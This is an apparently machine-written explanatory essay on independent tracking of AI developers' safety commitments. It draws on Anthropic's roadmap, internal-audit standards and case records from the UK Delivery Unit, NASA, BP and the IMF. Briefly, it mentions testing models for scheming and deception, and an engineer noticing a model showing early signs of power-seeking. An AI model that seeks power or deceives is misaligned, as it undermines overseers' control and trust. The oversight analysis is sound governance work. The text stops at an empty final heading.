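# Independent tracking of safety commitments inside AI developers

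## What commitment tracking is and why independence matters

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish promises about safety, such as to finish a piece of security work by a certain date, keep a protection in place, or add new protections if a model turns out to be dangerous. Commitment tracking means recording these promises, checking the evidence of progress, and reporting whether the company has kept them. Usually the people responsible for the work also report on it, but a company can instead give the reporting to a tracking team that has no responsibility for the work.

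Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In April 2026 it promised to finish the first phase of a security research project by May 15. That phase was to produce an inventory of the components Anthropic would need to run its main workflows under extreme security, such as on isolated networks, and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On May 5, Anthropic (2026) announced on the roadmap's page that it had moved the deadline to September 30. It said it had decided to put the relevant resources into a broader programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It added that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

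The reason may well have been good. To judge it, someone would need to know how far Phase 1 had got by May 5, whether the staff really moved to the other programme, and whether anyone had compared the benefits before the deadline came close. From outside, a project that managers sensibly postponed looks the same as one that got stuck. The difference matters here, since Anthropic said it would try not to weaken goals "because we simply can't execute". All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with some oversight powers over the company) can read the unredacted roadmap, but it would not show who was working on what in April. The team that owned Phase 1 knew, but its own deadline was at stake.

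### From commitment to closure

A safety commitment is a public or internal statement that a developer will do, maintain or refrain from something to reduce risk. A milestone is a dated, checkable step towards meeting a commitment. Examples are the Phase 1 inventory and the decision on next steps that Anthropic promised to make within two weeks of finishing it. A revised milestone is one whose date or content the developer changed after setting it.

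Changes to a commitment's content are harder to spot than changes to its date. Alongside Phase 1, Anthropic planned a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that a checker can trace them to a specific set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By October 2026 it was calling the work "inference verification", because the old name suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary. The correction is reasonable, but it also widens what can count as success. Outsiders can at least compare the wordings, since Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier versions.

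An output is what somebody did, such as writing a report or installing a control, and an outcome is the change in risk that the work was meant to produce. Anthropic promised an internal report by April 1, 2026 on how its rules for retaining customer data affect its ability to detect misuse, and finished it on March 29. It then had six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On May 5 it announced that it wouldn't, because other internal processes would push the work along. Anthropic met both deadlines, but that isn't evidence either way about the outcome, which is whether it now catches more misuse.

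Closure is the decision to record a commitment or milestone as met. Anthropic's archive lists the security research goal, including Phase 1, as completed on September 30, and on October 19 the company wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It reported an inventory of controls, along with prototype environments for testing how much the controls reduce productivity, and said it had not focused on physical security. On a strict reading, that omission doesn't prevent closure of Phase 1, because physical controls belonged only to the wider project. But Phase 1 did include an analysis of costs and timelines, and Anthropic did not say whether it had completed one. It also gave no date for the decision on next steps, which was due on October 14. The analysis may exist and the decision may have been made on time, but somebody has to ask about both before the status changes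 to "completed".

If the person asking gets an unsatisfactory answer, the next step is escalation, which means taking a disagreement or an overdue item to a higher authority, and ultimately to the board.

### Four types of commitment

Dated commitments (do X by a date) are the easiest to track, provided that someone defined the test for X in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty. The bounty rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic closed this goal early, reporting that an automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. A tracking team would follow such a goal well before the deadline to catch delays early, and at the end would compare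 the evidence with the original wording. Here, the team would at least ask why the goal covered chemical and biological weapons but the reported comparison covered only Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers.

A continuing commitment (keep X in place) is never finished. In 2023 several companies agreed to the White House's voluntary commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which include limiting access to unreleased model weights to staff whose jobs require it. A company can comply on the day it signs and fall out of compliance a year later without missing any deadline. The tracking team therefore has to check again on a schedule and after events likely to disturb the control, such as a reorganisation or a move to a new data centre. Even a simple schedule can slip. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its log of safety policy changes that in 2024 it had finished a round of model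 evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. It judged the risk minimal, lengthened the interval to six months, and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance.

Conditional commitments (if a capability appears, do X) are common in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if a model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, the company will extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses. Tracking such a commitment means checking whether the condition has been met as well as whether the company has responded as promised, and the condition is often harder to check. Another of Anthropic's triggers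 is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automated research could plausibly explain. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies "effective" scale by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by about 81. Even when this calculation is simple, deciding what caused the acceleration takes judgement.

Anthropic has already found it hard to judge whether a condition has been met. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research in the policy then in force, but it conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. A tracking team that waits for a commitment's owner to announce that the condition has occurred will never find the commitment overdue. Some conditions also depend on what other companies do. Anthropic has a set of commitments that apply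 only where it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

Aspirational commitments ("aim for X") are the hardest to track. The companies that signed the White House commitments also promised to prioritise research on the risks that AI poses to society, and it is hard to say how little research would break that promise. The tracking team can ask the commitment's owner to set a dated milestone for it. If the owner doesn't, the team should list the commitment as an aspiration and leave it out of any count of commitments kept, because otherwise companies with the vaguest promises will have the best records.

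The types overlap in practice. The goals on Anthropic's roadmap have dates, but Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" and says it will openly grade its own progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes the company's statement that falling short would "reflect poorly". Zvi Mowshowitz is more sceptical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the arrangement depends on trust because the company can change the roadmap at any time. He is right that nothing forces Anthropic to keep such a goal, but a dated goal still records what the company intended, and a tracking team can compare later statements with that record.

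### The three lines model, and what tracking is not

Organisations outside AI commonly use the three lines model to decide who checks whom. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, described the model in a position paper as a division of roles. The first line does the work and manages its risks; at an AI developer, it would include the engineers who train models and build safeguards. The second line is made up of specialists in risk, compliance or security who set and monitor the rules and challenge the people doing the work. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board, is independent of the managers it examines, and checks the other two lines. Internal audit provides assurance, which is a statement, backed by evidence from someone other than the owner of the work, that a control or process does what it should. In July 2026 the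 IIA replaced the paper with a new statement. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the new statement keeps the core structure.

A tracking team could sit with the risk specialists or with internal audit, and the choice affects its independence. Risk specialists take part in management's decisions, so in its earlier paper IIA considered them "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit can be independent, but only while it stays out of the work, so it should decline to give assurance on anything it runs or recently ran. For example, a tracking team can usefully help engineers write clear milestones, but somebody else should then judge whether those milestones were any good. The team still needs to talk to engineers to learn which delays matter, and IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance*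 (2026) notes that independence does not mean complete isolation.

Tracking also differs from testing a model. An evaluation measures what a model can do or how well a safeguard holds. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which tests them for scheming and deception. A tracking team uses such results as evidence, but it checks whether the developer ran the promised test on time and acted on the result as it said it would. For example, Anthropic said that a three-day delay improved its 2024 evaluations, but a tracking team would still record them as late.

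In an external audit, an outside firm examines an organisation against agreed criteria and reports its findings. The firm works for a defined period, whereas a tracking team updates its record all year. A good record gives the auditor something to test. At the end of 2025, there were few known audits of this kind in AI. Developers commissioned model evaluations and obtained security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that external or internal assurance covered compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

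Whistleblowing depends on someone noticing a problem and deciding to report it, sometimes at risk to their career. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could anonymously notify the executive in charge of the policy of possible noncompliance. In 2026 Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to make informal inquiries. A tracking team, by contrast, goes through every commitment whether or not anyone suspects a problem. It still needs whistleblowers, because a team that sees only the documents a commitment's owner provides can miss what the owner's colleagues know.

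### Knowledge and interest

The owner of a piece of safety work knows more about it than anyone else and has the strongest reason to report that it went well. Budgets, reputations and sometimes a product's release date depend on that report. These incentives can distort it even if no one lies, because after months of effort the owner can easily write "broadly achieved" and may believe it.

Owners sometimes report against their own interest. Anthropic volunteered the late evaluations, and in October 2026 it also admitted that it had tested its arguments about its models' alignment less extensively than it had intended. These admissions count in its favour, but readers see only the shortfalls that the company noticed and chose to publish, so they cannot tell what share of the total these represent.

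The drawback of handing the report to somebody else is that they start out knowing less and take up the time of people who know more. How much less they know depends on the question. Gomez and colleagues observe that auditing models requires scarce AI specialists, while auditing governance can rely on established methods and little technical tooling. For Phase 1, a competent generalist with access to staffing records could have established whether people moved to the other programme in May. Judging whether that programme reduced risk by more than Phase 1 would have done requires a security expert, preferably one who reports to neither project's head.

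Some of the evidence on whether this separation works comes from outside AI. It includes professional standards for auditors, case records from governments and from industries such as spaceflight, oil and finance, and statistical studies and experiments on independent checking. Research on measurement is relevant to how far anyone can verify progress on safety. The evidence from AI itself includes the public record of commitments kept, missed and rewritten, the developers' own documents, and the agreements and laws that have begun to call for independent checks.

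## What gives an internal team authority to challenge executives

Executives can put pressure on an internal auditor by replacing her with someone more agreeable, giving her a poor performance review, cutting her budget, declaring a subject outside her remit, sending documents late, or toning down her report before the directors see it. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's rulebook, set out specific powers to counter most of these tactics. IIA-Australia's *CAE Roadblocks* (2026) places risk specialists inside the management structure. A tracking team that sat with them would have these powers only if the board granted them.

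### The powers, and the pressure each one blocks

The auditor's most basic protection is that, under the standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. A chief executive who dislikes a finding can't simply sack her, though management gives its views on both decisions. Her day-to-day manager is usually an executive, ideally the chief executive, because that gives her enough standing to question everyone else. This works badly when her manager runs something she audits. The IIA gives the example of a head of audit who reports to the chief financial officer and examines the treasury, which reports to the same officer. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a tracking team that works for the head of research and checks the research department's promises.

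The head of audit has less protection over her pay. The board only offers "input" to senior management on her evaluation and pay, so an executive who can't dismiss her may still be able to cut her bonus. The protections also apply mainly to her. She must support staff who report unwelcome results, but a junior auditor who hopes to join a research team later has reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

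Cutting a team's budget can silence it even if no one alters its findings. The IIA therefore wants the board to approve the budget and staffing plan, and it requires the head of audit to tell the board the effects of any staff shortage, so the directors know when a lack of money has left an area unexamined. The board also approves the charter, which sets out what the team may examine. An executive who objects that a subject is outside the auditors' remit has to raise it with the board, because the IIA treats any attempt by management to narrow the approved scope as a threat to independence.

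The IIA also wants auditors to have unrestricted access to records, staff and premises, and it counts late replies as interference along with outright refusals. Late replies matter when tracking deadlines because a manager who hands over evidence three weeks late may have spent those weeks catching up. Executives at an AI developer will sometimes have a good reason to refuse access. Gomez and colleagues point out that access to technical information improves assurance but increases security risk. The auditor can't tell whether a refusal on security grounds is sincere without seeing the material, so the board has to settle the dispute.

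Direct reporting to the board stops executives from filtering the findings. According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide from the professional body for internal auditors in Britain and Ireland, the 2020 version of the Three Lines Model removed an ambiguous layer of "senior management" between internal audit and the board. The directors should also meet the head of audit without executives present at least once a year, and the IIA considers quarterly meetings better practice. The head of audit should normally tell senior management about these meetings, unless the conversation concerns something like an executive's misconduct.

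If the head of audit concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation is willing to bear, she must raise it with senior management, and if they don't resolve it, she must take it to the board. An executive might persuade her to drop the matter as a favour if escalating were optional, but because it is a duty, she can answer that she isn't allowed to.

The same procedure applies to overdue work. Auditors must record the status of promised actions in a tracking system and obtain a documented explanation when one is late. The head of audit must then decide whether the delay amounts to accepting too much risk. Anthropic published a reason for postponing its security research in May 2026. Under the IIA's procedure, someone outside the project would also have judged whether the delay was acceptable.

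If a company has never decided how much risk it will accept, an auditor will struggle to show that its managers have accepted too much. Tracking commitments is easier in this respect, because the team can show that the company has missed a deadline without first getting everyone to agree on how dangerous the delay is.

All of these powers depend on the board's cooperation. The standards apply to auditors, and the IIA can only list what it calls essential conditions for directors and executives to meet. BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*, an accounting firm's guide to the rules, argues that organisations should treat these conditions as mandatory. But unless a law or regulator steps in, nobody can force a board to accept them, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* acknowledge that some organisations aren't required to have internal audit. Some companies want the rules kept loose.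 While the IIA was revising the Three Lines Model in early 2026, the Society for Corporate Governance, which represents corporate secretaries, urged it to avoid interpretations that boards might take as prescriptive (Morrison 2026, *IIA Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update*).

### Reporting, requiring an answer and stopping a decision

An auditor who finds an unfinished safeguard could have any of three levels of authority. She might be able to report the problem to the board, require the responsible manager to answer in writing, or stop the model's release until the safeguard is finished.

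The IIA's standards give auditors the power to report and much of the power to demand an answer. An audit report must name the people responsible for fixing each problem and give a deadline. If managers reject a recommendation, both sides must have a chance to explain their position, and the auditors can attach a formal statement from each to the report. When managers decide to live with a risk, the IIA advises recording their reason, the date, and the name of the person who accepted it. The name probably matters most, because a manager can let a deadline drift without deciding to, but will think harder before signing a record of having chosen to accept the risk.

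The standards don't give auditors the power to stop a decision. The head of audit has to escalate an excessive risk, but the IIA says that resolving it is not her responsibility. Mims reports that the 2026 version of the Three Lines Model likewise keeps internal audit away from decision-making authority. The reason is that whoever makes a decision can no longer judge it independently. If an auditor approved a model's release and users later found a way around its safeguards, the board would normally ask the auditor whether the release was sound, and she would have to judge her own decision. The IIA applies the same logic when the head of audit temporarily fills in as a manager. An independent third party has to provide assurance for that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards.

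Giving the auditor a veto would probably change other people's behaviour too. Managers could treat the auditor's approval as ending their own responsibility, and engineers might be slower to admit doubts to someone who could halt their project.

An auditor without a veto can be right and still fail to stop a release. Gomez and colleagues, citing figures from 2024, say that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. Boards typically hold formal meetings at least quarterly, so a concern that arises just after one could wait for most of a release cycle. The auditor can call a director in the meantime, but the director has to be willing to act. A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, whereas many business mistakes can be corrected later at some expense.

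Somebody therefore needs the power to stop a release, and it makes sense to give it to the board, or to an executive whose decisions the auditors can review. The tracking team still makes one kind of decision itself, whether to close a commitment. If company rules forbid a release while any safety commitment is overdue, the team has a veto in practice, and executives will press it to close commitments. The team would keep more of its independence if the board could approve the release with the commitment still open, provided that a named person took responsibility for that decision.

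### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

The IIA wrote its standards for organisations of every kind. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies building the most capable AI models particularly need an internal audit team. He reasons that dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly during training or come to light only after release, and that nobody can test for all of them. Schuett acknowledges that some researchers doubt whether capabilities emerge suddenly, but his argument doesn't depend on sudden emergence, since a developer can also miss a capability that grew gradually.

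Schuett's next premise is that mistakes are hard to undo. Users find ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly. Developers sell access to them, some companies publish the weights, independent researchers often reproduce popular models within a year or two, and thieves may steal them. He adds that methods of assessing these risks are much less mature than those in nuclear power or aviation, so at least some of a developer's assessments will be flawed.

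He also argues that the people best placed to notice the flaws have reasons to overlook them. The engineers who build a model often also test it, and they have strong incentives to release it. Non-executive directors work part-time and get their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett found no sign that any leading developer had a team responsible for checking whether its risk management worked, though he relied on public information and may have missed such teams. He concludes that developers need internal audit because it gives the board information that doesn't come from management, including the head of audit's view of how far to trust the head of risk's estimate of the risks.

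The premises about surprising and fast-spreading models show that errors would have serious consequences, but they support slower releases or stricter outside testing just as well. The case for *internal audit* rests mainly on the gap between what executives know and what directors know, and Schuett's best examples concern that gap. For instance, several developers' safety frameworks committed them to pause if their safeguards proved inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is following its framework or just ticking boxes. They could also check how the testing team chooses its tests and whether other developers run any that it has left out.

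Schuett also proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. His example is an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. He admits that auditors don't typically play this role, but they could take her concern to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

Little direct evidence from AI companies supports this argument. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these aren't studies of AI developers. He calls for research on how effective an internal audit team is once a developer has set one up.

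Schuett concedes three limits, one of which is that internal audit slows things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors could have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might be in a developer's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard gave wrong answers in a public demonstration. That example is weaker than it looks, because a team that audits risk management might well have missed Bard's errors.

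He also concedes that senior managers can capture the team through informal influence, and that its value depends on people who are able and willing to find problems. He thinks these limits don't outweigh the benefits. He wants developers to use outside auditors as well, and he expects regulation will eventually be necessary because companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

### Four objections

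A company's employees cannot be independent of it if independence means having no stake in the company. The IIA defines independence more narrowly, as freedom from conditions that would stop the auditor from doing her work without bias. The powers over dismissal, budgets and access remove some of the worst of those conditions, but management keeps much of its influence over pay, and an auditor who owns shares in the company may profit from a release that she ought to question. Outside firms have a similar problem, because the client pays them and can hire another firm next year.

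Internal auditors also take on work that they might later have to check. In a survey described in the IIA's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy Between Internal Audit and Risk Management*, about 32% of internal audit leaders had at least some involvement in the risk specialists' work. Another survey, cited in the IIA's August 2026 bulletin, found that 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no danger to independence in the two groups sharing responsibilities. This is weak evidence because the respondents were judging their own profession's arrangements. However, Protecht, which sells risk-management software, warns in *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) that safeguards don't resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work. On balance, an employee with the right powers can tell a board things that executives would prefer it not to hear, but anyone outside the company should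 still want an outsider to check, and Schuett agrees.

Auditors may also not understand what they are looking at. Internal audit has traditionally focused on finance, and Schuett accepts that few candidates know both auditing and AI. He suggests hiring from both fields and training each group in the other's subject. The IIA also allows teams to bring in outside specialists or guest auditors. However, a generalist can do much of the commitment tracking.

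Where expertise is essential, it conflicts with independence, because the people best able to judge a safety team's work have often worked on that team or would like to. A researcher who joins the auditors shouldn't assess what she recently built. The developer could make her wait 12 months, as the IIA requires after a head of audit temporarily holds a management job, but by then some of what she knows about the company's models will be out of date. A developer would probably need to borrow experts from other teams or from outside for short periods, and have the permanent auditors write the conclusions.

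Audits can also make people feel safer than they are. In a footnote, Schuett mentions the old concern that an organisation may gain more from being seen to have an audit than from its findings. The footnote sits slightly awkwardly in a passage arguing that the first AI developer to set up internal audit would get most of the publicity benefits.

The danger is manageable inside the company because the IIA requires audit reports to explain any limits on what the auditors examined. A director who reads that they couldn't see a model's test results knows to be cautious about the conclusion. But more reports don't always help. Schuett warns that boards can suffer "assurance fatigue" when several groups of checkers work without coordinating. He writes that a board might believe its safety framework is effective without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it.

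The objection is much more serious for the public. Internal audit reports to the board, so outsiders may learn that the team exists but not what it found. If a developer cites its auditors as a reason to trust it but publishes none of their conclusions, the public shouldn't give the claim much weight.

The last objection is that a board controlled by the chief executive will take the chief executive's side when the auditor escalates a concern, and won't use the reports. The problem is worse in a company without a proper board. The IIA's definition of "board" can then include the head of the organisation and senior management, so the auditor would be reporting on executives to those same executives.

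The standards partly address this problem. If the governing structure undermines the team's independence, the head of audit must document how, and what safeguards might help. If she has an ethical concern about the board's chair, she should take it to all the directors. A written record has some effect even when the board ignores it, because a director who received a dated warning can't easily claim ignorance later, and a new board or a regulator may read the record.

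But the objection is mostly right. Internal audit can give a board information it lacks, but that doesn't solve the problem of a dominated board. Even directors who do act may lose, as some of OpenAI's did in 2023 when they fired Sam Altman and then had to resign themselves. They reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them, though Schuett says it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. Regulation could require developers to have an audit team, so that a chief executive couldn't abolish it, but the directors would still have to be willing to act on its reports.

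## Case records from government, spaceflight, oil and finance

Auditing standards set out what an independent checker should be able to do, but an organisation's leaders still have to listen to the checker. The British government, NASA, BP and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have each assigned someone to check whether the organisation was keeping specific promises.

None of the four cases has a comparison group, so any improvement during Tony Blair's second government may have come from extra money or better policies rather than its Delivery Unit. The cases are also a selected sample. NASA and BP brought in outsiders after fatal accidents, when the public was watching, and the IMF publishes most of the papers that its board considers. When a chief executive quietly ignores a tracker, few documents about it become public, so the published cases probably make tracking look more effective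 than it usually is.

### The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit

Towards the end of Blair's first term, his advisers and officials considering how to reform the centre of government saw that it lacked a team to make sure policies produced results. Progress in education had impressed Blair, as had Michael Barber, who was driving it, according to the History of Government blog's *The art of delivery* (2022). In 2001 Barber became the first head of the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit. Its remit covered 17 targets in four departments, which remained responsible for meeting them, according to Civil Service World's *Special delivery*.

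The unit made sure that the department had a workable delivery plan for each target. Progress then had to follow a trajectory, which is a forecast of the figures expected at each point along the way. For example, a department might promise to cut a waiting list from 1,000 people to 400 in three years. If new clinics take a year to open, the trajectory might be 950 after one year, 700 after two and 400 after three. A list of 950 after the first year would then be on track, even though a steady decline would have cut it to 800. If the list were still at 850 after the second year, the unit would know a year before the deadline that the department was behind. The department couldn't claim that it had always expected the gains to come at the end, because its own forecast was 700 by that point.

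Barber built the monitoring around fixed routines. His examples, in a talk summarised in the Institute for Government's *20 things about delivery*, were monthly notes to the prime minister and regular review meetings, or "stocktakes". The stocktakes tracked progress and identified problems, and Civil Service World's *Delivery driver* adds that they brought the prime minister's power to bear on solving those problems. The unit also helped solve them. Most departments cooperated, partly because meeting a target was good for their minister's reputation.

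The unit's power came from Blair. It reported to him, formally through the head of the civil service, and he gave it a significant amount of his own time, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *Public Impact Fundamentals*. A minister might have ignored Barber, but would have found it much harder to ignore a prime minister who had read the figures and could ask about them. But such a unit depends on one person's interest. The government abolished this one in 2010 and revived it in 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *Prime Minister's Delivery Unit*.

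The unit was not independent by the standards of internal audit. Its job was to get the targets met, and it helped improve the plans it then monitored. Barber had been chief adviser to the education secretary, whose department owned some of the targets. Closeness to the work helps in spotting delays early, so the lack of independence matters little there. It is a bigger problem when somebody has to declare a target met, because the unit would share the credit.

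Conway and Howes, in *How Keir Starmer's government can be built for delivery*, write that many people still see the unit as the gold standard, and governments around the world have adopted Barber's approach. This is evidence of the unit's good reputation, but evidence of its results is harder to find, partly because some British public services gamed their targets.

The trajectory would suit dated safety commitments. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its security research ten days before the deadline. A written forecast of where the work should have stood in early May would have shown the company's directors whether the project was already behind.

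### NASA's Return to Flight Task Group

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had come off its external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before a shuttle flew again. NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, appointed a group of outside experts, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check whether it did. Two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, led the group. O'Keefe set it up in July 2003, before the investigators published their report, so it could follow the work from the start.

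The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) assessed whether NASA had met the intent of each of the investigators' recommendations. Its final report quotes each recommendation, then gives the group's interpretation, NASA's actions and a verdict. Judging by intent makes it harder to satisfy the wording while missing the purpose, but it also gives the tracker more discretion, because someone has to decide what the intent was. The group published its interpretations, so readers could see where they disagreed with it.

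The group found that NASA had met the intent of 12 recommendations, and in some cases the evidence was very good. The investigators had discovered that nobody had properly tested the devices that catch the bolts between the tank and the booster rockets. Tests then showed that the devices had a safety factor of 0.956, below the 1.4 that the specification required. NASA redesigned the part and qualified the new version instead of trying to qualify the existing one.

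Another recommendation concerned NASA's definition of foreign object debris. In 2001, NASA had begun to record stray objects at Kennedy Space Center as "processing debris" if staff found them during routine work. It kept the standard term for anything found after the final inspection. The change made the more serious category smaller without removing any debris. After the accident, NASA went back to the industry's definition.

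The case for closing recommendations about behaviour was weaker. The investigators had found that the timetable for building the International Space Station put pressure on the shuttle programme. The Task Group accepted that NASA had dealt with this because new tools and processes "should preclude" undue pressure in future, although it couldn't yet know whether they would. It also warned that the shuttle's planned retirement date would affect whether the programme had enough resources, which suggests that it had doubts.

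The three recommendations that NASA had not fully met were among the most important. As Astronomy reported, they were to eliminate debris that could hit the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carries the crew), harden its heat shield, and develop a way to repair the shield in orbit. NASA had removed the foam that destroyed Columbia and added heaters to stop ice from forming, but the tank still shed debris that could cripple an orbiter. The Task Group did not blame the tank's engineers, who had met their requirements. Those requirements didn't match what the orbiter could survive. A tracker who only compared the engineers' work with their instructions would have closed the debris recommendation.

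NASA had a different reason for falling short on hardening the heat shield. It had drawn up a long-term plan but abandoned it after the president decided to retire the shuttles by 2010, which weakened the case for redesigning them. The group acknowledged this reason but still recorded the recommendation as not fully met, so readers could see both that the work was incomplete and why. A tracking team could treat a justified postponement at an AI developer the same way.

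Some people thought the verdict made NASA look worse than it deserved. Harwood (2005), in *Board*, reported that panel members attributed the shortfall partly to semantics and to how the investigators had worded the recommendations. The panel's chairman said he would be willing to fly on Discovery, the next shuttle due to launch. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the panel thought that NASA had made much less progress on repairs than on debris, but that the progress on debris had made repairs less urgent.

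The group could say that NASA had missed a requirement without implying that the shuttle was unfit to fly. It wrote that it "can not, and will not" judge the safety of the next flight, because that was NASA's responsibility. An unmet recommendation didn't automatically ground the fleet, so the group could be strict and leave the launch decision to NASA.

That person was Michael Griffin, who had replaced O'Keefe as Administrator and so had not chosen the people judging his agency. *NASA Fails to Fully Meet Final Return to Flight Recommendations* reported that the launch window was then three weeks away. The group published its executive summary on June 28, 2005, the day before a two-day NASA meeting on whether to fly in July. Discovery launched on July 26. Foam came off the tank again during ascent but missed the orbiter.

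The full report came out on August 17, seven weeks after the meeting, according to the Return to Flight Task Group. Around that time, Spaceflight Now quoted criticism of NASA's leaders that was much harsher than anything in the summary. The critics were concerned that senior managers had failed to correct poor programme management and had even "sent contrary signals" about whether rigour was necessary. Little of this was apparent from the summary, which praised NASA's "enormous effort". A director who has to make a decision on a set date needs the worst findings before then, even if the polished report comes later.

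### BP's independent expert

In March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel and give it full access to data, corporate records and employees. Former secretary of state James Baker chaired the panel. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) opens by stating that process safety accidents can be prevented. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and equipment under control, as opposed to protecting workers from falls and similar injuries. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP had taken declining personal injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe too.

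In May 2007 BP's board appointed L. Duane Wilson, one of the panel's 11 members, to monitor how the company carried out the recommendations at its five American refineries, as PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007) reported. Wilson knew what the panel had meant by each recommendation, whereas NASA's Task Group had to interpret recommendations written by others. But someone who helped write recommendations is less likely to notice that one of them was a mistake.

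Wilson's remit covered refineries because the last accident had happened at one. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010 while working for BP, was outside his remit. The disaster isn't evidence about how well he did his job, but it shows that a company can make progress on the commitments it tracks and still suffer a catastrophe elsewhere. An AI developer would run the same risk if it tracked only the commitments that followed its most recent incident.

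### The IMF moves the reporting to its auditors

The IMF lends to governments and advises them on their economies. In 2001 it created an Independent Evaluation Office to examine how well it does this and to make recommendations to the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries. When the Board endorses a recommendation, management writes an implementation plan that divides it into actions, assigns each action to a department and sets dates for most of them. The Board receives a regular monitoring report, now annual, on the progress of each open action.

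Until 2014 the IMF's Strategy, Policy and Review Department wrote the monitoring reports. It also leads the writing of the plans and has to carry out many of the actions. In 2013 an outside evaluation concluded that the follow-up process was "not working well", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO* (2013). In February 2014 the IMF gave the job of writing the reports to its internal auditors, hoping to make them more rigorous. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a before-and-after test of taking the reporting away from the people who do the work.

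The auditors could be strict. The IMF had promised to issue guidelines on how economists who leave a country team should hand over to their successors. According to the IMF's *Categorization of Open Actions in Management Implementation Plans* (2020), its departments issued handover procedures in 2014, which on a literal reading completed the action. But a 2015 survey found that staff often weren't following them, and the auditors refused to count the action as done. The department that wrote the guidelines would probably have counted it.

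However, strict reporting did not get the work finished. Four years after the auditors took over, Kaberuka, Chia and Meyersson (2018), in *Time for a reboot at a critical time for multilateralism*, still found substantial delays. They blamed the evaluation office for doing too little to persuade people, management for giving staff no incentive to care, and the Board for neither following progress closely nor holding anyone to account for the lack of it. They also thought the IMF was changing "only at the level of measured activity", without learning much. That year's monitoring report listed 32 actions as facing serious difficulties, and the Board endorsed it without a meeting.

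Kaberuka and his colleagues wanted the Board to discuss each monitoring report formally, and it first did so in February 2020. By then the number of actions in difficulty had fallen from 32 to 24. The IMF attributes the fall to preparations for the discussion, which made staff review eight stalled actions. For some, staff found something specific to deliver, and for others they improved the monitoring, which then provided evidence that they had already done the work. The Board's attention seems to have helped, but part of the fall came from better evidence of work already done.

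The IMF also reports that newer plans progress faster than older ones, and it credits reforms it made in 2014 and 2015. According to the IMF's *Tenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2020), 12 of the 16 actions that staff completed in the previous year came from plans approved after 2015. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the reforms, because staff probably finish the easiest actions in a plan first, so old plans have mostly difficult actions left while new plans still have easy ones. The IMF also began to insist on specific, dated actions at about the same time as it brought in the auditors, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

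### What the IMF does with late actions

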